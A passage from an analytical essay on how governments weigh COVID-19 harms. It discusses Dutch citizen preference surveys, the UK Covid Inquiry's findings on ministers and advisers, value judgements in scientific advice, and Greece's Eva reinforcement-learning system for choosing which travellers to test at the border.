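The average respondent would therefore favour a measure that prevents 1,000 deaths if it causes 10,000 lasting mental injuries, but not if it causes 20,000. The model also predicts how many people would support a strategy. In one comparison of two strategies, it predicted 54% support for the first. Cutting that strategy's mental injuries from 200,000 to 20,000 would add 0.69 to its utility and raise its predicted support to 70%.

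### Advice from 30,000 people

A week later, Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021) began a larger exercise, reported in *Public participation in crisis policymaking*. It was a participatory value evaluation, in which people see the options a government is considering and recommend a combination that stays within a limit. The options were eight ways to relax the lockdown between 20 May and 20 July 2020. The recommended combination could increase pressure on the health care system by at most 50%, and the website included a warning that any increase above 25% would overstretch the system.

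For each option, participants saw the expected pressure, deaths below and above the age of 70, lasting injuries and households spared a loss of income. The researchers varied these figures from person to person to measure their influence on choices. They recruited 3,358 people from a panel and then opened the website to everyone. Wide media coverage brought in another 26,293.

The volunteers wanted to relax restrictions more than the panel did. Their recommendations added 32% to the pressure on average, compared with 28% for the panel's. In the panel, 20% recommended reopening hospitality and entertainment and 45% advised against it, while among the volunteers more people supported reopening than opposed it.

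Mouter and colleagues modelled the value of each option as

value = e^(constant + weighted effects + chance)

The constant measures an option's appeal apart from the listed effects. Health care capacity that a bundle leaves unused also has value in the model. The researchers then ranked every bundle within the limit, using average, pessimistic and optimistic forecasts of the effects.

| Option | Constant | Forecasts under which the best bundle includes it |
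|---|---|---|
| Reopen contact professions, such as hairdressers | 3.19 | All three |
| Reopen hospitality and entertainment | 2.70 | None |
| Allow visitors in nursing and care homes | 2.69 | Optimistic |
| Reopen other businesses | 2.62 | Average, optimistic |
| Allow contact with direct family in other households | 2.51 | Average, optimistic |
| Let young people meet in small groups | 1.85 | Optimistic |
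| Lift all restrictions in the northern provinces | 1.66 | None |
| Lift all restrictions for people with immunity | 1.62 | None |

About 89% of the answers behind this table came from volunteers. Correcting for their high level of education didn't change the best bundle, but people who seek out such a website may also differ from others in ways besides education.

Mouter and colleagues report that participants weighed 100 deaths among people under 70 as heavily as 168 deaths among people over 70. The published margins of error barely support the conclusion that participants weighed the two groups differently, and the 168 falls to about 148 in a second version of the model that accounts for age, gender and education.

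The constants influenced participants' choices far more than the forecast deaths did. By the printed weights, reopening contact professions would have to cause some 30,000 more deaths among people over 70 to be as unattractive as lifting restrictions only in the north. This is an extrapolation, since participants saw figures of 200 to 1,000 such deaths for contact professions, but it shows how little the forecasts affected their choices. In written comments from a sample of 600, 122 people thought different rules for the north would be impossible to enforce and 113 thought they would undermine solidarity, which may explain why the forecasts had so little effect. Several scientists had recommended lifting restrictions only in the north because the region had few infections.

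### How the question changes the weights

Citizens can only weigh the effects that researchers list. Chorus and colleagues had planned to show deaths by age group, but dropped the idea after policy makers and analysts at the national public-health institute, RIVM, said that age was irrelevant to the trade-offs they faced. Officials had therefore ruled out age as a possible priority before citizens saw the survey.

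The two studies' results also differ on mental health. A lasting mental injury counted for a fifteenth of a death in the first study and had no detectable weight in the second. Their results on income are fairly similar. In the first study, 77 households with a lasting loss of income equalled one death. The weights in the second imply that 67 such households equal the death of one person over 70, and 112 equal the death of one person under 70.

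A later experiment, reported in RIVM's *Voorkeuren van burgers ten aanzien van de maatschappelijke gevolgen van het coronabeleid* (2023), directly tested how changing the list of consequences affects people's choices. About 2,200 people took part in late 2022, when the epidemic was relatively calm. One version of the survey listed deaths, physical and mental complaints, money problems and postponed operations, and the other added restrictions on daily life.

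| Accepted to prevent one death | April 2020 | Late 2022, restrictions not listed | Late 2022, restrictions listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with physical complaints | 10 | 110 | 36 |
| People with mental complaints | 15 | 153 | 62 |
| Households in financial trouble | 77 | 79 | 50 |

The difference between the years is weak evidence that values changed, because the 2020 survey described lasting injuries and the later one described complaints of at least three months. The difference between the last two columns is more troubling, because adding a sixth effect cut the number of physical complaints per death by two-thirds, from 110 to 36. If people had fixed weights, adding an effect that varies independently shouldn't change the trade-off between two others. Part of the drop may come from the analysis, since the weights RIVM prints for the second version imply 49 complaints per death rather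 than 36, though 49 is still less than half of 110.

RIVM's explanation is that mentioning restrictions draws attention to the harm done by measures and away from the harm done by the virus. Among the restrictions on freedom in the second version, participants gave closing bars and restaurants as much weight as 5,000 deaths, while compulsory masks and tests had no detectable weight.

Researchers can respond by running several versions, as RIVM did, and publishing the range of results. Listing every effect is harder, because people who already hesitate over six or seven figures would have to compare many more. Chorus and colleagues expect weights to differ between countries too, so another government would have to run its own survey.

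### Whose average

Chorus and colleagues also fitted a model that sorts respondents into three groups, each with its own weights. The exchange rates for children in this table follow from those weights.

| Share of respondents | What mattered to them | Disadvantaged children accepted per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Taxes above all; no clear weight on deaths | 6 |
| 29% | Nearly every effect, strongly | 12 |
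| 51% | Deaths and pressure on health care | 61 |

The overall figure of 18 doesn't describe any of these groups, and it depends on how the average is taken. Pooling everyone's answers gives 18, but averaging the exchange rates of different kinds of respondents gives about 37. The pooled figure gives more weight to people whose choices depended strongly on the numbers they saw, and the model can't distinguish caring more from answering more consistently.

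Suppose closing schools would leave 30 children with a lasting disadvantage for each death prevented. A program using the pooled figure would keep the schools open, and one using the other average would close them. If each group voted by its own exchange rate, closure would win 51% to 49%. The survey data don't determine which procedure is right, because that depends on whether strong preferences should count for more than weak ones.

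Averages can also leave out the people who are harmed. Nobody under 18 took part in the first survey, so only adults decided how many children's schooling could suffer to prevent one death. Older respondents tended to accept fewer. Highly educated women aged 66 to 74 would accept about 24 children being disadvantaged in their schooling to prevent one death, while men aged 18 to 25 with little education would accept 52. Chorus and colleagues call older people's reluctance surprising, given their own risk from the virus. The reluctance is less clear among the oldest respondents, since people over 75 would accept nearly as many as people aged 26 to 35.

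A government can use the differences between groups instead of hiding them. RIVM recommends that ministers acknowledge when a decision goes against some groups' priorities, explain why, and consider extra measures to reduce the harm to those groups. Used this way, the survey tells ministers who will object and why, which is more useful to them than a single number.

### Unsettled preferences and rights

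Few people had thought about such trade-offs before 2020, so participants may have improvised their answers. About a third of those in the larger exercise said it had changed their opinion, though more than 70% were convinced of the advice they ended up giving. Mouter and colleagues concede that people would probably form better preferences by discussing the options with others and questioning experts. But France's citizen convention on climate lasted six months, whereas the Dutch study took under four weeks from first design to final results. A government could get some of the benefits of both by holding the long discussion before an epidemic and using a quick survey during it to check whether opinions had changed.

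Chorus and colleagues defend their weights by pointing out that the implied price of a death, about €2.3 million, is close to the €2.6 million the Dutch government uses for road safety. The match is encouraging, but it depends on pooling everyone's answers, and the price differs widely between the three groups. An experiment on Dutch vaccination policy at TU Delft, the researchers' university, produced a price of €1 million.

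Even stable preferences wouldn't justify every restriction that a majority supports. In the sample of 600 comments, 17 people described family visits to nursing homes as a fundamental right, while 10 wanted vulnerable people shielded so that the rest of the country could return to normal. Under average forecasts, the best bundle did not include these visits. A resident who wanted to see her daughter before dying could reasonably deny that the preferences of 30,000 other people settled the matter.

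Many participants rejected special rules for immune people because they wanted equal treatment. But if a reliable test showed that someone could not infect others, a wish for national unity would be a weak reason to keep that person at home. Participants also worried that immunity tests were unreliable, which is a much better reason and one that new evidence could remove.

Only 5% of participants thought that their advice should count for more than that of experts, and 69% thought it should count for less. The question didn't separate forecasts from value judgements, so it is unclear whether participants wanted epidemiologists to set the trade-off weights or only to predict infections.

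### What the government did with the answers

Mouter and colleagues sent draft results to the health ministry and RIVM on 4 May 2020 and final results on 6 May. On 6 May the government announced that contact professions would reopen, the option with the most support. It also kept the same rules for the whole country. The researchers had no contact with parliament and say they don't know whether their results had any influence. Because the decision came only two days after the draft, coincidence is at least as likely as influence.

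Citizen surveys had a more official role two years later. RIVM and its partners questioned 5,000 people about long-term policy. The ministers Kuipers and van Gennip (2022) wrote to parliament on 1 April that these studies had given valuable insights for talks with business and other sectors about precautions.

The letter named two equal goals, keeping society and the economy going and keeping health care accessible, but did not turn the citizens' answers into weights. Without units, "equal" does not specify how many postponed operations would justify closing a restaurant. A scientific review of the strategy, *Wetenschapstoets conform artikel 3.1 Comptabiliteitswet 2016* (2022), cited the citizen study but found the framework for weighing the goals unclear. RIVM wrote that in late 2022 there was still no empirical basis for weighing health against other interests, and it shared its new results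 that December with the government's advisory team on social impact.

### From a survey to a reward function

The first Dutch study's exchange rates could go into a reward function almost directly, with every harm converted into deaths:

reward = − (deaths + physical injuries / 10 + mental injuries / 15 + disadvantaged children / 18 + households with lasting income loss / 77)

Taxes and pressure on health care would each need a separate term. Building a simulator that predicts all these effects would be harder. Reymond and colleagues' model of Belgium counts lost school contacts, but somebody would have to estimate how many weeks of closure leave a child permanently behind. The designers would also have to keep the program near the range that citizens considered. Respondents compared plans with 8,000 to 18,500 deaths, and their answers don't show whether they would use the same exchange rate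 at 100,000.

The constants in the larger study showed that people care about the measures themselves, which a reward based only on outcomes would also leave out. The systems of Khadilkar and Luo and their colleagues set separate restrictions for each district, which many Dutch participants would have called divisive. To respect their view, a designer would have to penalise or forbid unequal rules.

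Designers would also have to check the estimates for errors. In RIVM's experiment, the weight on deaths has the wrong sign for one group, which makes up 15% of respondents. RIVM interprets this as a low priority on preventing deaths, but a program that used the number literally would count each additional death as a benefit.

Mouter and colleagues had a computer find the best bundle by citizens' weights, but it chose one plan for two months and did not learn to respond to an epidemic as it developed. Kompella, Colas, Iannucci and Luo and their colleagues did train policies to respond in this way, but took their weights from other sources. Surveys could still have helped to catch implausible weights. Khadilkar and colleagues, for instance, equated a death with two and a half infections, most of which would have been mild. Dutch respondents equated a death with ten lasting physical injuries,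 and no plausible change in the wording of the questions would eliminate that difference.

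## Advisers and ministers in the United Kingdom

Ministers can learn the public's priorities from surveys, but in most democracies they decide how to weigh one harm against another. They rely on advisers to predict what each option would do. Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, described this division of labour as "science advisers advise and ministers decide". Heather Hallett, a retired judge and chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025) that ministers had far better advice on the epidemic than on the economic harm of restrictions.

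### Who advised on health and who on the economy

Scientific advice came from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which Vallance chaired with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. A subgroup of modellers, SPI-M-O, compared results from several universities and passed them to SAGE. SAGE's minutes gave ministers a single consensus view, and Vallance and Whitty described the range of opinion around it when they briefed the prime minister. Neither group's role included assessing the economic consequences of infections or restrictions.

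Economic advice came mainly from the Treasury (the finance ministry), which had no model of how a pandemic would affect the economy. Clare Lombardelli, its chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that officials modelled individual decisions, such as how school closures would affect parents' ability to work. They never estimated the loss of jobs or output from a lockdown, or the losses from not having one. They thought too much was unknown, including how people would behave.

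This was a real difficulty, but a forecast of the economy under lockdown is of little use without a forecast of the economy under a growing epidemic to compare it with. Suppose output would fall by £20 billion with a lockdown and by £15 billion without one, because frightened customers would stay at home. The lockdown would then cost £5 billion, but a minister who saw only the first figure would think it cost £20 billion.

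In September 2020, ministers were considering a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. A briefing for the chancellor, who heads the Treasury, called it "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but did not analyse the economic effect of not imposing one. In October, Prime Minister Boris Johnson wrote on a strategy paper, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis".

The Treasury also had a different role from SAGE. Ministers determine the positions that Treasury officials take in negotiations with other departments, according to a submission on the Treasury's work that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published. The Treasury was therefore both the main source of economic evidence and an advocate for a policy. This makes it more important for outsiders to be able to check its evidence, but they rarely could. The government had published 684 SAGE papers and minutes by the end of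 April 2021, according to the UK Government's *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*, but it did not publish the economic advice.

Even Vallance could not tell how the Treasury reached some of its figures. In October 2021 it estimated that a set of winter restrictions called Plan B would cost £18 billion. The Independent reported that Vallance wrote in his private notes, "No evidence, no transparency, pure dogma and wrong throughout". He later said he had probably written this in frustration late at night, but still thought the economic analysis lacked transparency.

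The prime minister and other senior ministers were supposed to bring the two kinds of advice together, with help from a Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government. Robert Harrison, an official who had come from national security, expected to find an equivalent of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which combines evidence from many sources into one assessment for ministers. He told a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that there wasn't one.

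Officials discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury already had the expertise. The government also did not develop a single model of the epidemic and the economy. Lombardelli thought such a model was unworkable, while other witnesses thought it was possible. Simple research models such as EpidemiOptim already combined the two in 2020, though they represented the economy crudely.

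Scotland went further in comparing different kinds of harm. From April 2020, its government used a framework of four harms: illness from the virus, damage to other health care, harm to society and harm to the economy. But Hallett found little evidence that decision makers in any of the four nations received substantive economic modelling.

### What the Inquiry recommended

Hallett found that scientists often did not know what the government was trying to achieve. John Edmunds, an epidemic modeller on SPI-M-O, said that the group was slow to model lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 and spent less time on them than it should have, because it was not clear to him that ministers would find such radical measures politically acceptable. In Wales, a scientific adviser asked at his first meeting what the strategy was and was told, essentially, that it was to reduce "harm or harms". A modeller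 could not use that to compare a policy that closes schools with one that leads to full hospitals.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* cites modelling that imposing the March 2020 lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July. According to the summary, the Cabinet often had only a marginal role in major decisions, although its senior ministers are supposed to share responsibility for them.

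Ministers also obscured their own part in the decisions. They used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett objects that this made it sound as if scientists had dictated the policy, and says it may have contributed to the abuse some of them suffered. Johnson told the Inquiry that he had realised in late February that many decisions would involve "complex moral and political dilemmas" for elected politicians to resolve, but his government kept using the slogan.

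Hallett recommends that governments publish economic and social advice as well as scientific advice during an emergency, unless there is a good reason not to. She wants a central taskforce in each nation to commission advice and bring it together, and a strategy group to decide on major restrictions with the Cabinet involved. She also wants advisers to provide a range of options, and the Treasury to be ready to model what would happen without restrictions. But none of her 19 formal recommendations would require ministers to state how much of one harm they would accept to avoid another.

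The UK Government (2026) broadly agreed in its March response. It plans to set up a taskforce in the Cabinet Office during a long emergency, and its default model has one Cabinet committee for strategy and another for operations. A new pandemic strategy also commits the health department to preparing options for restrictions, with ways to reduce their unequal effects.

The response is much weaker on publication. It refers to guidance that SAGE papers will appear "as and when appropriate", but makes no specific promise to publish economic or social advice. It leaves disclosure to the government of the day, on the grounds that sharing advice could sometimes cause harm. The Inquiry may return to the subject, since it held hearings on the economic response in late 2025 (HM Treasury, *Module 9 Opening submissions*, 2025) and has yet to report on them. Its seventh report, in November 2026, covers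 testing and contact tracing.

### Why ministers should decide

The argument for leaving trade-offs to ministers has four steps:

1. Evidence cannot settle how much harm from restrictions is worth accepting to reduce harm from a virus. This is a value judgement.
2. When a value judgement binds everyone, people who answer to the public should make it.
3. Ministers answer to the public through parliament and elections, and scientific advisers do not.
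4. Advisers should therefore supply only options and probabilities, and ministers should choose.

A submission in defence of SAGE, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), says that balancing the competing considerations is the job of elected politicians.

The first step is hard to dispute, as France's first lockdown shows. The next two give ministers a better claim than scientists to set the exchange rate, but they don't justify every way of setting it. A prime minister who decides with a few aides is less answerable than one who has to persuade the Cabinet and Parliament. The weakest point is the word "only" in the conclusion, because it depends on advisers being able to produce options and probabilities without making value judgements of their own.

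### Whether advice can be free of values

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgements when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

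Decision theory gives his point a simple form. If a scientist wants to minimise the expected harm from mistakes, the probability at which to accept a hypothesis is

threshold = harm of wrongly accepting it / (harm of wrongly accepting it + harm of wrongly rejecting it)

Suppose advisers have to tell a minister whether open schools are driving an epidemic, and the minister will close the schools if they say yes. They should say yes when the probability is above 50% if a needless closure is as bad as a missed chance to slow the epidemic, or above 20% if the missed chance is four times as bad. At 30%, the right answer depends on how bad they think it is for children to miss school.

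Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability, say 30%, and let whoever has to act set the threshold. This has a clear advantage in government, where the same finding may matter to an education minister considering school closures and a hospital manager ordering beds. A mistake would have different consequences for each, so no single threshold suits both.

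SAGE only partly followed Jeffrey's advice. Its minutes graded the confidence behind some statements but not most, and they left out minority opinions. Hallett recommends that future minutes show the level of confidence and explain the causes of any uncertainty. This would help, but advisers who write "high confidence" instead of giving a number still have to choose a cut-off, the kind of decision that Rudner argued requires a value judgement.

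Ministers also need to be able to use probabilities. Vallance wrote in June 2020 that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". Politicians often mistook scenarios for forecasts, although scenarios only explore what would happen under certain assumptions. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, said that a prime minister given several scientific opinions would ask which one to listen to and end up relying on one person's view. The training Hallett proposes for ministers and officials could reduce this problem. Poor numeracy among ministers makes Jeffrey's proposal harder to carry out, but it does not show that the proposal is wrong in principle.

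Rudner had anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% still accepts the hypothesis that 30% is the right figure. Defenders of Jeffrey can answer that people can hold a degree of belief without first accepting a claim about it. I find that answer fairly convincing, but it doesn't address the choices modellers make before they have any probabilities to report.

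In *The Epistemic Risk in Representation* (2022), Stephanie Harvard and Eric Winsberg argue that modellers already take risks when they decide what to represent, because the model may turn out to be inadequate for its purpose. For instance, a model that treats all contacts alike may predict total infections well but be useless for choosing between closing schools and closing bars. Whether that makes it a bad model depends on which questions matter. With two colleagues, they also examined the value judgements in a model of COVID-19 vaccination, and urged modellers to explain such judgements in terms non-experts can understand and to involve the public in making them.

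Silva, Del Valle and Plank (2025), in *Ethical considerations in infectious disease modelling for public health policy*, use school closures to show how value judgements enter models. Modellers often compare closing schools with keeping them open, which leaves out options such as staggered reopening, or keeping schools open while closing restaurants. A model may also omit the extra time children spend with their grandparents when schools close, so it cannot show whether closures put older people at risk. Silva and colleagues want parents, teachers and social scientists to help choose what to model. They also point out that governments often set the questions, so modellers do not make all the value judgements themselves.

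SPI-M-O's slow start on lockdowns is a British example of the same problem. The modellers' guess about what ministers would accept affected which options they studied. Jeffrey's remedy would not have helped, because advisers cannot report the probable results of a policy that nobody has modelled in detail. It might have helped if ministers had said clearly that they would consider a lockdown.

The fourth step of the argument is therefore too strong, but a weaker version need not give advisers control of the trade-off. Advisers can tell ministers which value judgements went into a model and ask them to decide any that would change the recommendation.

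### A study that leaves one weight to policy makers

Doyle, Cumming and colleagues (2024), in *When should lockdown be implemented?*, try to divide the work in this way. They simulate an epidemic in a population of a million and compare four strategies, which tighten and relax restrictions at different hospital numbers. In the simulation, partial lockdown cuts transmission by 40% and lockdown cuts it by 70%.

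| Strategy | Start partial lockdown | Start lockdown | Relax to partial lockdown | Lift all restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious easing | 100 patients | 500 | 150 | 50 |
| Suppression | 100 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Slow control | 200 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Rapid control | 300 | 450 | 350 | 200 |

The policy maker chooses a weight, w, between 0 and 1. A higher w gives more importance to hospital admissions and less to restrictions. The best strategy is the one with the lowest cost:

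cost = sum over all days of [w × admissions / 30,100 + (1 − w) × u² / 252.5] + e^(2 × (peak patients − capacity))

Here u is the share by which restrictions cut transmission, 0.4 in partial lockdown and 0.7 in lockdown. Doyle and colleagues print every constant, so readers can work out what they had decided before anyone chose w.

They first settled how the burden of restrictions grows as the restrictions tighten. Squaring u makes a day of lockdown count as much as three days of partial lockdown. Without the square, it would count as much as 1.75 days. The formula also measures restrictions by how much they reduce transmission rather than how much they disrupt people's lives. If better classroom ventilation cut transmission as much as closing the schools, the formula would treat the two as equal burdens.

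The second is the normalisation, which divides admissions by 30,100 and restrictions by 252.5, the highest total for each in any scenario that Doyle and colleagues ran. Together with w, these divisors determine the exchange rate.

| w | Admissions equal to one day of partial lockdown | Admissions equal to one day of lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 172 | 526 |
| 0.25 | 57 | 175 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 58 |
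| 0.75 | 6 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 6 |

A w of 0.5 means that a day of lockdown is worth imposing if it prevents more than 58 admissions in a population of a million, or about 3,300 in a country the size of England. The value may be mistaken for equal concern for both harms.

The rate also depends on which strategies the researchers included. If they had added one that kept the population in lockdown for all 1,080 days, the divisor for restrictions would have risen from 252.5 to about 529. At the same w, a day of lockdown would then have counted as much as 28 admissions. Adding a strategy that no government would choose could therefore halve the weight of lockdown relative to illness without the minister changing anything.

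The third is the limit on hospital patients. The rest of the formula adds up to at most 1, but a peak one patient above capacity adds e², or about 7.4. A strategy with such a peak therefore ranks below any strategy that stays within capacity, whatever the value of w.

All four strategies are possible with a capacity of 1,250 patients, but a capacity of 1,000 rules out cautious easing and slow control, because their first waves peak at 1,052. A health minister might prefer opening a temporary ward for 52 patients to accepting a strategy with more lockdowns. The formula excludes that option, and the limit does not depend on how long the hospitals would be over capacity.

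Within these constraints, the best strategy depends heavily on w. Over one year, it is either suppression or slow control. Over longer periods, each of the four strategies is best for some combination of w and hospital capacity. In the simulations with a vaccine, a high w favours suppression, especially if the vaccine arrives early and most people get it. A lower w favours slow or rapid control, depending on when the vaccine arrives and how many people it protects.

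Nobody knew in early 2020 when a vaccine would arrive, so Doyle and colleagues also assign probabilities to different dates and levels of coverage. In their optimistic case, the vaccine arrives after 420 days on average and reaches 75% coverage. Suppression then has the lowest average cost for intermediate values of w. It does less well if the policy maker wants to limit the cost in the worst 5% of cases, because a late vaccine means years of restrictions. A minister therefore has to choose both w and how cautious to be. Doyle and colleagues leave both choices open, in line with Jeffrey's view.

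Their formula has no term for deaths, and they acknowledge that it leaves out harms such as cancelled operations and damage to mental health. A minister could not weigh those harms by changing w. A minister would also find it easier to choose w from a table of admissions per day of lockdown than from a scale between 0 and 1.

### Whether ministers should state the trade-off

Doyle and colleagues want policy makers to be explicit about their objectives, but ministers may have reasons to avoid this. A published exchange rate would invite headlines about the price the government puts on a life, perhaps just when it needs people to follow the rules. Leaving objectives unstated can also let ministers who disagree about values agree on a plan. One might support a four-week lockdown to protect hospitals, and another because it could save the Christmas trade. If they had to agree on a value of w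 first, infections might double before they reached a decision.

Some ministers may not have a fixed rate at which they would trade one harm against another. Dutch citizens gave quite different answers when researchers added one more harm to the list, and there is no reason to think politicians are more consistent. Ministers may need to see complete plans before they know what they would accept.

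These are good reasons not to demand a single number in advance, but they don't justify hiding the trade-off afterwards. Ministers have a better claim than scientists to make the choice because the public can hold them to account for it. If voters can't see which harms a government accepted and which it avoided, they can't judge whether it chose well. The trade-off also remains when it is unstated, and modellers have to guess which options and harms matter to ministers.

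The fear of headlines also seems exaggerated. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which recommends treatments for the health service in England, publishes the price it will normally accept for an extra year of healthy life. This has caused arguments over individual drugs, but the system has survived. The comparison is limited, because a lockdown restricts everyone's freedom and is therefore more contentious.

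Governments could meet most of the demand for accountability by publishing the options they considered, the predicted harms of each and the reasons for their choice. Suppose a government chose a 30-day lockdown over a 20-day one because it expected the extra ten days to prevent 2,000 hospital admissions, but rejected a 40-day lockdown that it expected to prevent another 500. If those were the only harms it considered, it judged a day of lockdown to be as harmful as somewhere between 50 and 200 admissions. Voters could debate that range even if ministers had never agreed on a number.

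This calculation would use the forecasts that ministers had at the time, which avoids a major weakness of the weights that researchers inferred for American governors. But the government would have to publish its economic and social forecasts alongside the scientific ones, and the March 2026 response does not commit it to doing so.

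## Expert oversight in Greece's border testing and in European law

Many researchers who build epidemic control systems expect experts to check the recommendations before a minister acts on them. In the 2022 version of their Belgian study, Reymond and colleagues write that public-health experts should interpret its results carefully, and "in a much broader context of economics, well-being and education". Their team came mainly from computer science and epidemiology, so most of that expertise would have to come from outside the team.

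They don't specify what these experts should see, when to involve them or what happens if an expert objects. Those details determine whether an expert can be an overseer, someone responsible for checking a system's recommendations and able to reject them.

An overseer who saw only the summer's totals would miss the new wave that some of the Belgian policies allow in late August. An epidemiologist would need the weekly infections under each policy to notice it. An education researcher would want to know which pupils could keep learning at home, but the Belgian model does not track this.

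When experts join matters just as much. An education researcher who joins after the program has been trained can object to a plan that closes schools, but can't bring back a similar plan that keeps them open if the program has already discarded it.

The effect of a refusal also depends on which rules apply afterwards. An overseer who rejects a plan to reopen schools keeps them closed if existing restrictions stay in force until everyone agrees on a replacement, but opens everything if the restrictions lapse. Somebody has to choose that default in advance, and the choice can matter more than the overseer's expertise.

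### How Eva chose whom to test

In the summer of 2020 Greece wanted tourists back but could test only about one in six arriving households. Eva, a reinforcement learning system, chose which travellers to test at all 40 points of entry from 6 August until about the end of October. Its designers published their results in *Nature* in 2021 and a shorter account later (Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*).

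Eva's objective was to find as many infected travellers as possible over the season:

infections found = sum over days, entry points and traveller types of (tests × chance of infection)

Testing at each entry point could not exceed the number of tests available or the number of travellers arriving there. Choosing whom to test was difficult because nobody knew the chance of infection for each type of traveller, and that chance kept changing.

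Eva estimated it from the test results of the previous 14 days. Only one or two travellers in 1,000 were infected, so for a country with few visitors the raw results meant little. The designers therefore combined them with the average for all types:

estimate = S / (S + n) × average + n / (S + n) × share positive among the n travellers tested

Here S, which the program fitted to the data, sets how much weight the average gets. Suppose S is 200 and the average is 0.2%. If one of 50 travellers from a country tests positive, the raw rate is 2% but the estimate is 0.56%. If 100 of 5,000 test positive, the raw rate is still 2% and the estimate is 1.9%.

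If Eva had always chosen the travellers with the highest estimated infection rates, it would have had no recent results for everyone else and could have missed a new outbreak in a country that had seemed safe. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploitation, which uses existing results, and exploration, which gathers new information. Eva scored each type of traveller by its estimated infection rate plus a bonus for the information another test would provide. It assigned tests to nearly all high-risk arrivals and a few from every other type.

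Laboratory results took one to two days. A program that waits for results before updating its estimates will keep sending tests to the same uncertain group in the meantime. Eva instead reduced its uncertainty about a group as soon as it assigned a test, as if the expected result had already arrived.

In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues recalculated the plan for 1 September without this correction. The program would have tested more than half the travellers from a country with 0.54 infections per 1,000, but only about 30% of those from a country with 2.89. With the correction, it tested nearly everyone from the second country and very few from the first.

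### Results against random testing

The Greek government had originally planned to test travellers at random. The designers estimated how many infections that plan and three others would have found with the same number of tests at each entry point. The other three would have tested travellers in proportion to their home country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests.

| Alternative | Eva's infections found, relative to the alternative, August and September | October |
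|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 times as many | 1.36 times |
| Cases per head | 1.45 times | 1.09 times |
| Deaths per head | 1.37 times | 1.13 times |
| Share of positive tests | 1.25 times | 1.14 times |

*Interpretable O.R. for High-stakes Decisions*, a summary of the project, reports that Eva found twice as many infections as traditional testing, a claim that rounds up the best of these figures. Eva's advantage shrank in October because fewer tourists came and Greece could test 31% of them instead of 18%. Choosing whom to test matters less as the share tested rises, and makes no difference if a country can test everyone.

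These comparisons are estimates, since Greece did not run the alternatives, but Eva's own test results make them fairly credible. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 travellers arrive from a risky country and 9,000 from a safer one. Eva tests 80% of the first group and finds eight infections, which implies about ten in total. It tests 10% of the second group and finds two, implying about 20. Random testing with the same 1,700 tests would cover 17% of each group and find about five infections, half of Eva's ten. This calculation works only because Eva tested some travellers of every type, so the exploratory tests also made it possible to check the system afterwards.

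Bastani and colleagues think published national figures did worse because tourists differ from the people their home countries test. Tourists are probably younger, richer and more willing to take risks. Eva measured infection among the travellers themselves.

### Why finding cases is easier than weighing lockdowns

Eva did not have to weigh one kind of harm against another when it assigned tests. The number of tests available each day was fixed, so testing one traveller meant not testing another, and the designers could measure both options in infections found. The harm from closing a school and the hospital admissions the closure prevents have no such common unit.

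Eva also got feedback much faster than a government does when it sets restrictions. It made thousands of choices a day, and the results came back within two days. A government may change its restrictions a few times in a summer, and the effect on hospital admissions takes weeks to appear. Keeping a tenth of its towns open at random just to improve its estimates would also draw serious objections.

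Even so, the objective contained value judgements. It counted every infected traveller equally, whether the person planned to hike alone or visit a nursing home. It also gave no weight to spreading the burden of testing fairly. Random testing would have given every arrival at a given border crossing roughly the same chance of being tested, while Eva tested almost everyone from some countries and almost nobody from others. This inequality is easier to accept when the burden is a swab than it would be if the burden were two weeks of quarantine.

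### What Greek officials and experts decided

The national COVID-19 scientific committee decided which tests to use. According to Bastani and colleagues, neither the committee nor the European Union had approved rapid tests that summer, because of doubts about their accuracy. Greece therefore used only PCR tests, which need specialised laboratory machines, and new machines would have taken three to six months to get.

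This ruling involves a value judgement, because how accurate a test must be depends on its purpose. Suppose that 1% of travellers are infected and a border can run either 10,000 laboratory tests that detect 95% of infections or 20,000 rapid tests that detect 60%. The laboratory tests would find 95 infected people and wrongly reassure five, while the rapid tests would find 120 and wrongly reassure 80. Eva's objective would favour the rapid tests because it counts only infections found. A committee that worries about infected tourists who believe they are healthy could reasonably choose the laboratory tests.

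The Secretary General of Public Health set the testing budget for each entry point. The designers also influenced these budgets by arguing for pooled testing, in which a laboratory mixes five people's samples and retests them separately only if the mixture is positive. With two infections per 1,000 people, this takes about 21 tests per 100 people instead of 100.

A familiar trade-off appeared when officials chose which laboratories would serve which entry points. Their planning formula was

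score = expected infections found − β × number of transport routes − γ × number of entry points using two kinds of swab

The weight β is the number of infections that justifies one more route. Bastani and colleagues report that officials were "reluctant or unable" to put a figure on such comparisons between public health and money. The designers therefore varied the weights and showed officials the resulting networks on a chart, much as a Pareto front shows a minister a range of restrictions. The networks ranged from 31 to 43 routes, and the extra routes added only slightly to the number of infections found. Officials could then use their knowledge of the islands and ferries to choose a network without stating a value for β.

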